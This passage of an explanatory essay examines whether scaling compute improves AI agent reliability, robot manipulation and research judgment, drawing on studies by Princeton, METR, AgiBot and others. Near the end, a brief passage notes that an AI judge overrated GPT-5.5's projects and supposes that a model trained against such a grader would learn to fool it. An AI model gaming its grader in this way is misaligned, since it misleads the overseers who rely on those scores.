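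Real checkers miss some wrong results. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and retries until a checker accepts the result, and the checker never rejects correct work. If the checker catches 90% of wrong results, the success rate rises to about 98%. If it catches half of them, the rate reaches only 89%, however many attempts the developer pays for. Software tests can be good checkers, but the Center for AI Safety's AI judge for freelance projects passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

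The errors aren't independent either. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs at a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon at which four runs in a row succeed is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual one. It would be four times shorter if tasks of equal length were equally hard and failures followed a constant hazard, because four successes in a row would then be as likely as one success at a task four times as long.

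On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third, always failed at another third, and always succeeded at the rest. If it has a 50% chance at each mixed task, three attempts with a perfect checker would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if all failures were independent. Unlimited attempts would raise it only to two-thirds. The model lacks some ability needed for the tasks it always fails, so much of what looks like unreliability in these data is missing capability.

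### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, who include the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures:

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out the same | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
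| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is informative | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Calibration means that when an agent claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always claims 80% confidence and succeeds at 80% of tasks has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so a user can't tell which results to check.

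The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that includes web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. The team had dropped another 24 τ-bench tasks because of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

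Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs therefore scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five, while an agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36. This means a model becomes less consistent when it learns to do a task it always failed in four runs out of five. Smaller models may have scored so well partly because they fail the same tasks every time.

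The study is good evidence that higher success rates don't automatically bring the other qualities. It can't show how much compute reliability takes, because it compared models by release date and accuracy, and a point on a reliability scale isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy. It also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and an AI model judged the safety violations. One of its measures, how well agents recognize their own failures, bears directly on whether more compute can improve reliability, because an agent that recognizes a failure can try again.

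### Does reliability need new ideas?

Narayanan had discussed this question with Ajeya Cotra a year before the study, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (*Asterisk*, 2025). They disagreed about why capable agents were still not dependable enough to book travel.

Narayanan thought that agents learn to handle unusual cases mostly by doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits the speed of progress. Companies must wait for failures to happen, and customers don't want to suffer them. He also found tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

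Cotra proposed testing whether a small team could build an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it had to be slow and expensive and check everything three times. Narayanan said that success would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute could solve reliability without innovations.

Cotra thought agents lacked one or two capabilities, above all noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from few examples. She disagreed that their capabilities were already excellent and that all they needed was slow progress toward near-perfect reliability. Once the missing capabilities reached human level, she thought, agents might become reliable without a huge amount of real-world data. She suggested that 10 million practice runs at video games might reduce the real examples an agent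 needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that the gap between capability and reliability didn't have to take long to close, though he thought it probably would.

Small errors compound over long tasks, so Cotra's missing capability would be very valuable. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right also notices 90% of its mistakes and redoes those steps, its errors fall about tenfold, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Under Ord's constant hazard, a tenfold cut in errors would otherwise take about twelve times as much effective compute.

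The evidence on self-correction is mixed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports, from records of failed runs, that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. But Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination, which is close to what Cotra meant by noticing errors, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. τ-bench's tasks are more structured, which fits Narayanan's concern that skills from tidy settings don't carry over.

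### Driverless cars

Driving looked like a nearly finished AI capability, then took decades to become dependable. In 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course with no one aboard. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the cross-country trip.

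The error arithmetic explains part of the delay. A system that steers 98% of the way leaves about 57 miles of a 2,850-mile trip to a person, and a driverless taxi has nobody to take over. Proving that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. The United States has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a single death to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse than human drivers.

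A bet gives some support to sceptics about the timing. In 2010, Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, and his friend Ryan Avent bet on the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026, though one bet is weak evidence about the rate of progress.

Where they operate, driverless cars now appear to be safer than human drivers. Waymo's researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same areas. They estimated 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury and 92% fewer injuring pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, from a handful of cities, and its staff can advise the cars remotely in uncertain situations. Still, the last improvements were achievable despite the slow start.

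In 2025, Waymo's researchers trained models of various sizes on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's path. The error fell as a power law of training compute, as it does for language models, and larger models also drove better in simulation. A small model could compete with a larger one by sampling many predictions, but beyond a certain point the larger model used inference compute more efficiently.

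This is evidence that scaling improves driving, but it doesn't explain the 25-year delay. During that time, engineers also built better sensors and detailed maps, gathered rare cases from the road, and restricted the service to places they had prepared. A car must decide within a fraction of a second using the computer it carries, so it can't reason for an hour or take a vote among a thousand attempts as a mathematics model can. Waymo's curves relate compute to prediction errors and performance in simulated driving, but crashes on real roads are too rare to give a similar curve. The delay is therefore better evidence that reliability takes time than that it takes an unusual amount of compute.

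## Does robot manipulation improve with scale as language did?

Unlike a driverless car, which is supposed to avoid touching anything, a robot that clears a table has to touch every object on it, gripping a glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Factory robots have handled parts for decades, but mostly because engineers fix the position of each part and program the movements. AI still can't reliably handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. Robotics researchers are trying to change that by training one large network on as much data as they can collect, the method that worked for language.

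### How developers train a robot model

Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes how the robotics company Astribot built one, Lumo-1. Astribot started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on text and images. It then turned recorded arm movements into tokens. Software reduced each movement to a few waypoints and replaced each step between them with the closest match in a library of common small motions. Each motion in the library is a token, so the model predicts the next motion just as a language model predicts the next word. Lumo-1 produces at most 1.33 seconds of movement at a time.

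Astribot trained the model first on images with questions about space and planning, then on recordings from many kinds of robot, and finally on recordings from its own two-armed robot, with written reasoning added. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for things like how close the predicted movement came to the recorded one. None of the rewards depended on whether a physical robot finished a task. To teach the model a new task, such as folding a towel, Astribot usually fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 400 recordings of that task.

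This is imitation learning, in which the model learns to copy demonstrations. People often make these by teleoperation, or steering the robot by remote control.

A newer design, the world-action model, has one part that predicts what the cameras will see if the task goes well and another that works out which movements would lead there. The robot maker AgiBot argues in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) that this lets developers use more kinds of data. The first part can learn from video with no record of movements, and the second from robot recordings without instructions, including failed attempts.

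### Why robot developers run short of data before compute

Developers of language models could use books, web pages and code that people had written for other purposes. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that robotics has no such ready-made collection. Someone has to run a robot or a simulator to record what the robot saw, how it moved and what happened next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *RoboInter* that the existing recordings are expensive and closely tied to the robot that made them.

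*Physical AI* (2026), a survey by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares the main ways to collect data:

| Source | Example of output | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 135 demonstrations an hour | Little, but each hour takes a robot and an operator |
| Handheld gripper | 1,400 demonstrations in 12 person-hours | The robot arm's own movements, and usually force |
| Video from a head-mounted camera | About 1,400 demonstrations an hour | Robot commands and force, and human hands differ from grippers |
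| Simulation | The equivalent of 6,500 hours in 11 hours | Accurate contact, friction and soft materials |

Training data that is easier to collect is less like the work the robot will do. Teleoperation is the closest match, but it is slow. For DROID, a large public dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 movements, about 1,500 per person.

Simulation lets a developer turn compute into robot data. *Physical AI* describes a model that learned only from 630,000 simulated movements and matched one that had learned largely from real robots. In a smaller comparison, where the simulated tasks closely matched the real ones, fewer than eight simulated examples were as useful as one real example. These results are strongest for tasks that depend mainly on shape and position, such as picking up a box. When the outcome depends on friction or bending, a simulator needs real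 measurements to be accurate. In a study of robots pushing objects, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew.

The survey cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest teleoperation datasets contain about a year of robot experience, whereas a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a vision-language model. Companies have since collected more robot data. In 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI reported more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, or about 31 years of continuous recording, which would shrink the gap from 100,000-fold to about 3,000-fold.

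Generalist has recorded more hours than a 45-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake, which is about 263,000. People become skilled with their hands long before that age. This fits Erdil's view that the brain has better learning algorithms for such skills, although people also have a sense of touch and learn from their own mistakes. Robots may therefore need less data than language models did, if someone finds a better way to learn from it.

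Robot models have also used little training compute. Astribot trained Lumo-1 on about 407 billion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than GPT-2 used but less than a thousandth of GPT-4's total. This excludes the compute used to train the Qwen model that Lumo-1 started from.

A developer could run the same data through the model many more times, but repeated data soon lose their value. *Mind to Hand* fits a formula for this, the data-constrained scaling law, which researchers first developed for language models:

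loss = B / D^β + E

D = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times the model sees it again, and R\* sets how quickly the repeats lose value. D is the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect. E is the floor, and B and β are fitted numbers. If R\* were 5 (an invented value), 5 repeats would make the data worth 4.2 times their original amount, and 20 repeats would make them worth 5.9 times. Going from 5 repeats to 20 would take 3.5 times as much compute and give 42% more effective data, and no number of repeats could take the total beyond six times the original amount.

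Astribot's formula closely predicted the loss Astribot measured as it repeated its pick-and-place data. But Astribot used only one model size and didn't test whether the formula also predicts a robot's success.

Compute sometimes limits robot models. Generalist found that models with roughly a billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. AgiBot ended some training runs when they reached its compute budget. As datasets grow, robot developers may come to need compute as much as language developers do.

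### What happens as the data grow

*Physical AI* describes a 2024 study in which Lin and colleagues trained robots on single tasks, varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. They then tested real robots in new environments with new objects. Performance rose roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks. Teaching a narrow skill can therefore take little data, but getting one model to do many things takes much more.

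Pretraining on many tasks reduces the data a robot needs to learn a new one. The survey describes a Toyota Research Institute study in which a pretrained model needed three to five times less data on a new task to match a model trained on that task alone. The team ran blind trials on both real and simulated robots. The advantage grew when test conditions differed from training conditions, but the pretrained model gave mixed results without fine-tuning.

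Several developers have measured how the loss falls with more data. Generalist reported, in a blog post that was not peer reviewed, that its model's error in predicting movements on held-out data fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. This error does not measure how often a robot succeeds.

In *EgoScale* (2026), Zheng, Niu and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, measured how both training loss and real-robot performance changed with the amount of human video. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people using their hands. Software estimated the wrist and finger positions and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. Each doubling of the data lowered the loss by almost the same amount. The team then fine-tuned each model on demonstrations of five tasks, including unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The real robot's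 average task completion, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.30 with the model trained on 1,000 hours and rose with each larger dataset.

AgiBot ran the most useful test for comparing the low-hanging-fruit and steady-gains views, because it used 100 tasks and no fine-tuning for any of them. The tasks included pouring, stacking, folding and closing drawers, with objects and rooms that the model had never seen. AgiBot trained four versions and tried each of them ten times on every task with two kinds of robot:

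| Hours of data in the final training stage | Success, robot with most of the data | Success, robot with under 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

On the first robot, the first two increases in data brought gains of about 9 and 8 percentage points per tenfold increase, and the last brought about 22. Progress was therefore speeding up, contrary to the low-hanging-fruit view. The number of tasks at which the robot succeeded at least once rose from 39 to 76, or about 18 more tasks per tenfold increase in data. This is a rare direct measure of task spacing, though for data instead of compute.

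All four versions started from the same pretrained parts, which were trained on 39,000 and 32,000 hours of recordings, so even the 300-hour model had built on far more than 300 hours of data. The larger runs also used more compute. A 44% success rate is low for tasks that a child can do.

As a crude estimate, a 90% success rate would take about 11 million hours of data if success follows an S-shaped curve and continues at the pace of the last increase, or about 130 million hours at the average pace across all four versions. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, recording 11 million hours would cost about $320 million, plus the cost of the robots, which a large technology company could afford. These estimates assume that the curve stays the same over a range hundreds of times larger than the one AgiBot tested.

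Some skills improved much more than others, and the gains were closely related to how much data each skill had. Wiping had 824 hours of data and succeeded 77% of the time, while sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and succeeded 3% of the time. Closing zips had only 16 hours, and the robots failed all 240 attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, ten times more data was associated with a gain equivalent to going from 50% to 87% success. This can't prove that the data caused the difference, because developers may collect more recordings of skills that robots do well. But one skill, straightening objects, stayed at 0% until the robots were trained on the largest dataset, when it reached 30%, so a skill that shows no progress can still improve with more data.

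Other studies found similar results. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar for three kinds of robot. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that models trained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human video, succeeded more often on real robots as their loss fell. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), the loss of models that predict the consequences of a robot's movements fell predictably as model size and data grew, and the models became better at planning.

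| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Environments, objects, demonstrations | Success of real robots in new places |
| Toyota Research Institute | Pretraining data and tasks | Success of real and simulated robots after fine-tuning |
| Generalist | Hours of data and model size | Prediction error only |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hours of human video | Prediction error, and task completion by a real robot after fine-tuning |
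| *GE-Act 2.0* | Hours of mostly robot data | Success of real robots without fine-tuning |
| *Mind to Hand* | Repeats of the same data | Prediction error only |

### The price of precision

Many of these tasks tolerate errors of a centimetre or more, but plugging in a cable or assembling a machine requires greater precision. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of data needed grows as the tolerance shrinks.

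They used a simulated robot arm and three tasks whose difficulty they could adjust: inserting a square peg into a square hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 millimetres, stacking slender blocks, and rolling a ball through a target. A program that knew the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations for the first two tasks, and a model trained by reinforcement learning produced them for the third. The team trained more than 100 models, typically on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, and tested each one hundreds of times.

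For a fixed tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

failure rate = constant × N^(−k)

For the peg, k was 0.72 at a clearance of 10 millimetres, 0.35 at 5 and 0.19 at 4. Halving the failures therefore took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres, 7 times as many at 5 and 38 times as many at 4. Tighter tolerances raised both the number of demonstrations needed to start succeeding and the number needed for each later improvement.

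A second formula gives the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate:

log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance, c is a limit the system can't get past, and m and n are fitted numbers. As P approaches c, the fraction and N both grow without bound. Xu and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but their two formulas agree only if it is 2.

For 90% success with the peg, c is 2.35 millimetres, m is 28.62 and n is 7.42. At a clearance of 10 millimetres, 28.62 / 7.65 is 3.74, and adding 7.42 gives 11.16. Two to that power is about 2,300 demonstrations. At 5 millimetres, the fraction is 28.62 / 2.65, or 10.8, and the total of 18.22 gives about 305,000. The same calculation gives these figures:

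| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28.5 million |

At the survey's example teleoperation rate of 135 demonstrations an hour, collecting 305,000 demonstrations of one skill would take about 2,300 hours, and collecting 28.5 million would take about 211,000. Improving reliability also takes proportionally more data at higher precision, and vice versa. Going from 50% to 90% success takes about five times the data at a precision of 10 millimetres and about 160 times at 5 millimetres.

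This is the clearest support in robotics for the low-hanging-fruit view. In language and in AgiBot's test, each tenfold increase in data brought a fairly steady or growing gain. Here, each millimetre of improvement multiplies the data needed by more than the last one did. Going from 5 millimetres to 4 takes about 93 times the data, and the formula implies that going from 4 to 3 would take roughly 100 million times.

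The largest figures are extrapolations, though. Xu and colleagues extended the line from their first formula to estimate how many demonstrations a 90% success rate would need, and didn't train anything on 28.5 million. They then fitted the second formula to those estimates, so its excellent fit at high success rates is partly a fit to the first formula's predictions. They also had only five or six tolerances for each task, which is few for choosing between this formula and another steep curve. They tested no physical robots.

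The limit c also depends on the rest of the system. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, while making the task less varied lowered it to 1.00. Clear demonstrations mattered more than a skilled demonstrator. The original program paused at the hole to correct its alignment and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. A bolder program that pushed the peg straight in succeeded only about half the time, but a model trained only on its successes had a limit of 1.27 millimetres.

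So a developer who wants precision may do better to buy a camera than to collect a hundred times more data. Engineers have also long achieved high precision with hand-written control methods that need no training data. The steep curve is for robots that learn precision by copying demonstrations, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would follow it.

Their experiments also show that "harder per unit of compute" can be the wrong description. Within the range they tested, greater precision required more demonstrations but barely any more compute per run. Each training run took about 20 hours on one A100 chip, and most ran for a similar number of steps. Model size mattered in one case, the ball-rolling task. A small network learned it so erratically that no scaling law fitted its results, while a larger one followed the law closely.

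### Why a lower loss may not mean more success

Language models with lower loss have generally been more useful. The connection is weaker for robots, because the loss measures how closely the model's movements match recorded ones, while success depends on what happens to the object.

*Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out data performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often. Xu and colleagues also found that lower error in predicted movements didn't reliably mean more successes, so they counted successes instead.

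One reason is that small errors lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. If its hand drifts a centimetre to the left, the model sees a view it never trained on, so its next movement is worse, and the errors grow. In the worst case, the expected total error rises with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can produce 100 times as much error. If the training data also show how to recover, the error can rise only in proportion to length, but demonstrations of perfect performance rarely include recoveries.

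The loss can also be high for a correct action. If the robot can pick up a cup by the handle or the rim and the recording shows the handle, a model that chooses the rim gets a worse score. The loss also averages over every moment of a movement, but success may depend on the half-second when the fingers close.

These objections are consistent with the finding by Zheng and colleagues and *UniWAM* that lower loss went with better real-world performance. Both compared models trained with the same method on different amounts of data, and in that setting a large fall in loss probably reflects greater skill. Loss is less useful for comparing different methods or choosing between versions of one model. Generalist's power law is therefore evidence that its models were still learning, but it doesn't measure how quickly its robots were becoming dependable.

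### What the scaling laws leave out

A scaling law that measures data in hours treats every hour as equally informative. *Physical AI* objects that many robot recordings are nearly identical. A thousand recordings of the same cup on the same table contain much less information than a thousand varied ones. The survey also notes that a law based on training compute leaves out the robots, the operators and the time they spend putting objects back between recordings, which may be most of the cost.

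Nie and colleagues add that each factor that varies multiplies the number of physical conditions a robot can meet. For illustration, ten kinds each of object, lighting, camera position, surface and clutter make 100,000 combinations, and experience with each factor on its own doesn't cover them. Language models also face a vast number of combinations, but the web already contains a great many of them. AgiBot's robots did generalise to new objects and rooms, so a model doesn't need to see every combination, though nobody knows what share it needs.

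They also describe a "retraining tax". When a robot fails with an unfamiliar bowl, its developer has to collect new data, retrain the model and check that it hasn't lost any old skills. Their alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, uses a few demonstrations to write a reusable procedure for each step, and calls separate robot tools for geometry, contact and control. It checks the result of each step before continuing and saves the procedures that work.

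The system averaged 99.9% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions. Without any demonstrations, the same approach completed some tasks but not reliably enough to save. Nie and colleagues hypothesize their own scaling law, in which errors on future tasks fall as a power of the robot's reusable experience.

If this works as well on physical robots, progress in manipulation would depend partly on the compute that developers already spend on language models. The rise in Fable 5.2's score on the simulated two-armed robot is consistent with this. But a general model can decide what to do next even if it can't feel whether a screw has caught its thread. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about RT-2, a 2023 Google model trained on both web data and robot recordings. Web data helped it follow unfamiliar instructions, but its physical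 skill was still limited by the movements in its training data.

### Who ran the tests

Many of the results for real robots come from the companies that built them. AgiBot designed the 100 tasks, set the criteria for success and ran the trials, though it fixed the criteria in advance and reported its failures, including the zips. NVIDIA's researchers also tested their own model, which folded shirts with up to 88% success after a single robot demonstration. Its training data already included other kinds of folding.

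Physical Intelligence, whose models many other developers compare theirs against, reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could work in homes absent from its training data. According to *Physical AI*, 97.6% of the examples in the model's first training phase came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes. This is a company's account, but it suggests that data from one setting can help in another.

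Outside comparisons have problems too. Astribot tested Lumo-1 against π0.5 and its predecessor on six tasks, such as serving water and packing a toy, and Lumo-1 scored higher on all of them. Astribot trained all three models on the same recordings, but it competes with Physical Intelligence and chose the tasks. It also ran only ten attempts per task for each model. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

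The Toyota team also tested its own model, but blind trials reduce the risk that testers will favour one version. The best evidence would come from outsiders who choose new tasks and run hundreds of blind trials. Such tests are less common than in language because they cost more to run than language tests, where a computer can mark thousands of answers overnight.

### Earlier on the same curve, or on a different one?

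Results so far suggest that manipulation may be at an earlier point on the same curve as language. Loss falls smoothly with more data, as it did for language, and success rises. *Physical AI* cites Sartor and Thompson's analysis of 327 papers, which found that robots' performance improved as a power law in data, model size and compute, and faster than performance on language tasks. Their average mixes very different tasks and measures, so the comparison with language is weak. AgiBot's results are better evidence because the gains had not flattened at 30,000 hours and extended to a robot that supplied less than 2% of the data.

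Robot models are also still small. If Lumo-1 is typical, developers could increase training compute about a thousandfold before reaching GPT-4's level. They have lacked enough suitable data to use that much compute, but human video, simulation and robots that record their own work could all relieve the shortage. On this account, robots struggle in kitchens today largely because their models have been trained at too small a scale, as was the case for language models that struggled with exams in 2019.

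The opposing case starts with the lack of touch data. People adjust their grip by feel, but the cheapest data, from video and handheld grippers, usually contains no force measurements, and simulators reproduce many touch sensors poorly. More hours of the same recordings won't fill that gap. Hardware also limits what robots can do. In AgiBot's tests, one robot often dropped large cups while shaking them because its gripper couldn't hold them steadily. The other robot did better at shaking and stirring, despite having far less training data of its own, because its gripper was wider. More compute can't change a gripper's shape, although a better model might learn to use two hands.

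The need for precision is the strongest reason to expect manipulation to improve differently with scale than language did. Readers can usually understand text with a slightly wrong word in it, but a slightly misaligned peg won't go into its hole. If the formula Xu and colleagues fitted holds on real robots, more demonstrations will help much less as tolerances tighten.

The two cases apply to different tasks. For coarse work like wiping, pouring and picking things up, the evidence favors the steady-gains view, and the main obstacle is the cost of data. For fine work, collecting more of today's demonstrations looks like a poor strategy, and progress will probably depend on sensors, hands and ways of learning from failure. Neither case shows that manipulation needs the unusual amount of compute that Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect, because researchers have rarely had enough data to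 find out. AgiBot or another developer could learn more by repeating the 100-task test with 300,000 hours of data and adding tasks with progressively tighter tolerances. If both kinds of task kept improving, the precision law would look like a limitation of one simulated robot. If only the coarse tasks did, it would look like a general limit on learning by imitation.

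## Can scaling deliver open-ended research and judgment?

The main reason to expect open-ended research to lag behind mathematics and coding, even if compute keeps growing, is that success in research is harder to verify. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, so it should work well on tasks that people can check quickly, such as a robot pushing a peg into a hole, and badly on choosing a research question or judging a result. A scientist who picks a poor question may need years to find out, and colleagues may still disagree about whether it was poor.

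Newspapers and researchers resumed the argument in November 2026, when METR published its latest results. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says the central question is how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

### Why judgment is hard to practise

Feedback on a research direction can arrive very late. The main ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision already existed in the 1980s. A system that chose to pursue them in 1985 would have waited more than 25 years for its reward, and until then it would have learned from every disappointing experiment that the choice was wrong.

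Checking an idea can also take far more compute than coming up with it. Suppose a model proposes a change to how developers train language models, and testing it takes a training run of 10²² FLOP, an invented figure about two and a half times what GPT-2 took. A million practice attempts would then take 10²⁸ FLOP, or 500 times GPT-4's training run, not counting the compute the model used to think. A program can check a million sums with almost no compute. On this account, research judgment is harder per unit of compute because practising it requires running the experiments.

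Research results are noisy too. Good researchers have many ideas that fail, and poor ones are sometimes lucky. If one model's ideas work 30% of the time and another's 20%, a developer would have to test about 290 ideas from each to be fairly sure of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. In arithmetic, by contrast, a given answer gets the same reward every time.

Experts don't always agree about what counts as success, even in software. METR asked four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, without telling them which were which. The reviewers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Training a model to please one reviewer would often reward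 it for matching that reviewer's preferences.

### How a developer could train it anyway

Supporters of the steady-gains view can reply that judgment may carry over from easily checked work to open-ended research. A model that has run thousands of small experiments has seen which early results held up, much as a research student learns by working on other people's questions. Pretraining also exposes models to a great deal of human judgment in reviews, textbooks and arguments between specialists.

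METR's code study is a partial test, because the benchmark's automatic tests check whether code works, while the maintainers also cared whether it was well written. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected human code, the models' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. The approval rate also rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, though METR considers the evidence for that difference weaker.

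Only part of the gain carried over. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the maintainers' complaints shifted from code that didn't work to code that worked but was of poor quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 did much worse than the Claude models. This is evidence against the view that good judgment simply follows from passing more tests, since models from two developers can have similar benchmark scores but different code quality. The difference may depend on what else each developer trained for.

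Developers can also train a second model to predict what experts would say, and use its predictions as the reward. This grader can be useful even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose 5 of 100 research ideas are worth pursuing, and the grader approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. It would approve 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones, so about 17% of the approved ideas would be good, compared with 5% of the original set. A model trained on those approvals would at first learn something about which ideas are good.

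Reinforcement learning rewards any output the grader approves, including output that fools it. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge rated GPT-5.5's freelance projects far too highly, though nobody had trained GPT-5.5 against it. A model trained against such a judge for months would probably find more ways to fool it.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to turn judgment into a prediction task. A developer could show a model the plans for two past experiments and ask which one worked better. The results are already recorded, so each question takes almost no new compute, and a large laboratory has plenty of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. But those records contain only ideas that somebody thought worth trying. A model can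 learn from them to choose between two plans that OpenAI's researchers would both have considered, but it can learn much less about a direction none of them had thought of.

### METR's judgment tasks

The most direct test so far is in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, which added tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the design. In the other, a model scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared its scores with people's.

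METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence and a useful evaluation is one METR would want to run. On that reading, models are getting better at designing evaluations, but they started from a level at which nobody would use the results.

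A rate of progress is hard to estimate from this. The press summary omits how many designs METR scored and how many people scored them, and moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a large improvement or a small one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Even if METR repeated the exercise every few months, its researchers' standards might rise as they saw better designs.

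In the philosophy result, models scored arguments less well than people did, and scoring arguments is close to what a model grader has to do. If models are also worse than people at scoring research proposals, a developer who used model graders to train research judgment would pass the graders' weaknesses on to the model being trained. But philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the models' scores have to be compared with human judgment, and a model that disagreed with people because it had spotted a real flaw would lose marks for it.

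Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists behind the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has much more data, drawn from what its researchers ask coding agents to do. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46% between March and October 2026. A task counts as a success if the agent finished it without a person stepping in, so the rate depends partly on the person. A researcher who misses a mistake doesn't step in, and an impatient one may step in when the agent would have managed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take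 people a lot of effort to correct.

Success varies widely with the kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*) and TechRadar each give some of OpenAI's figures. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
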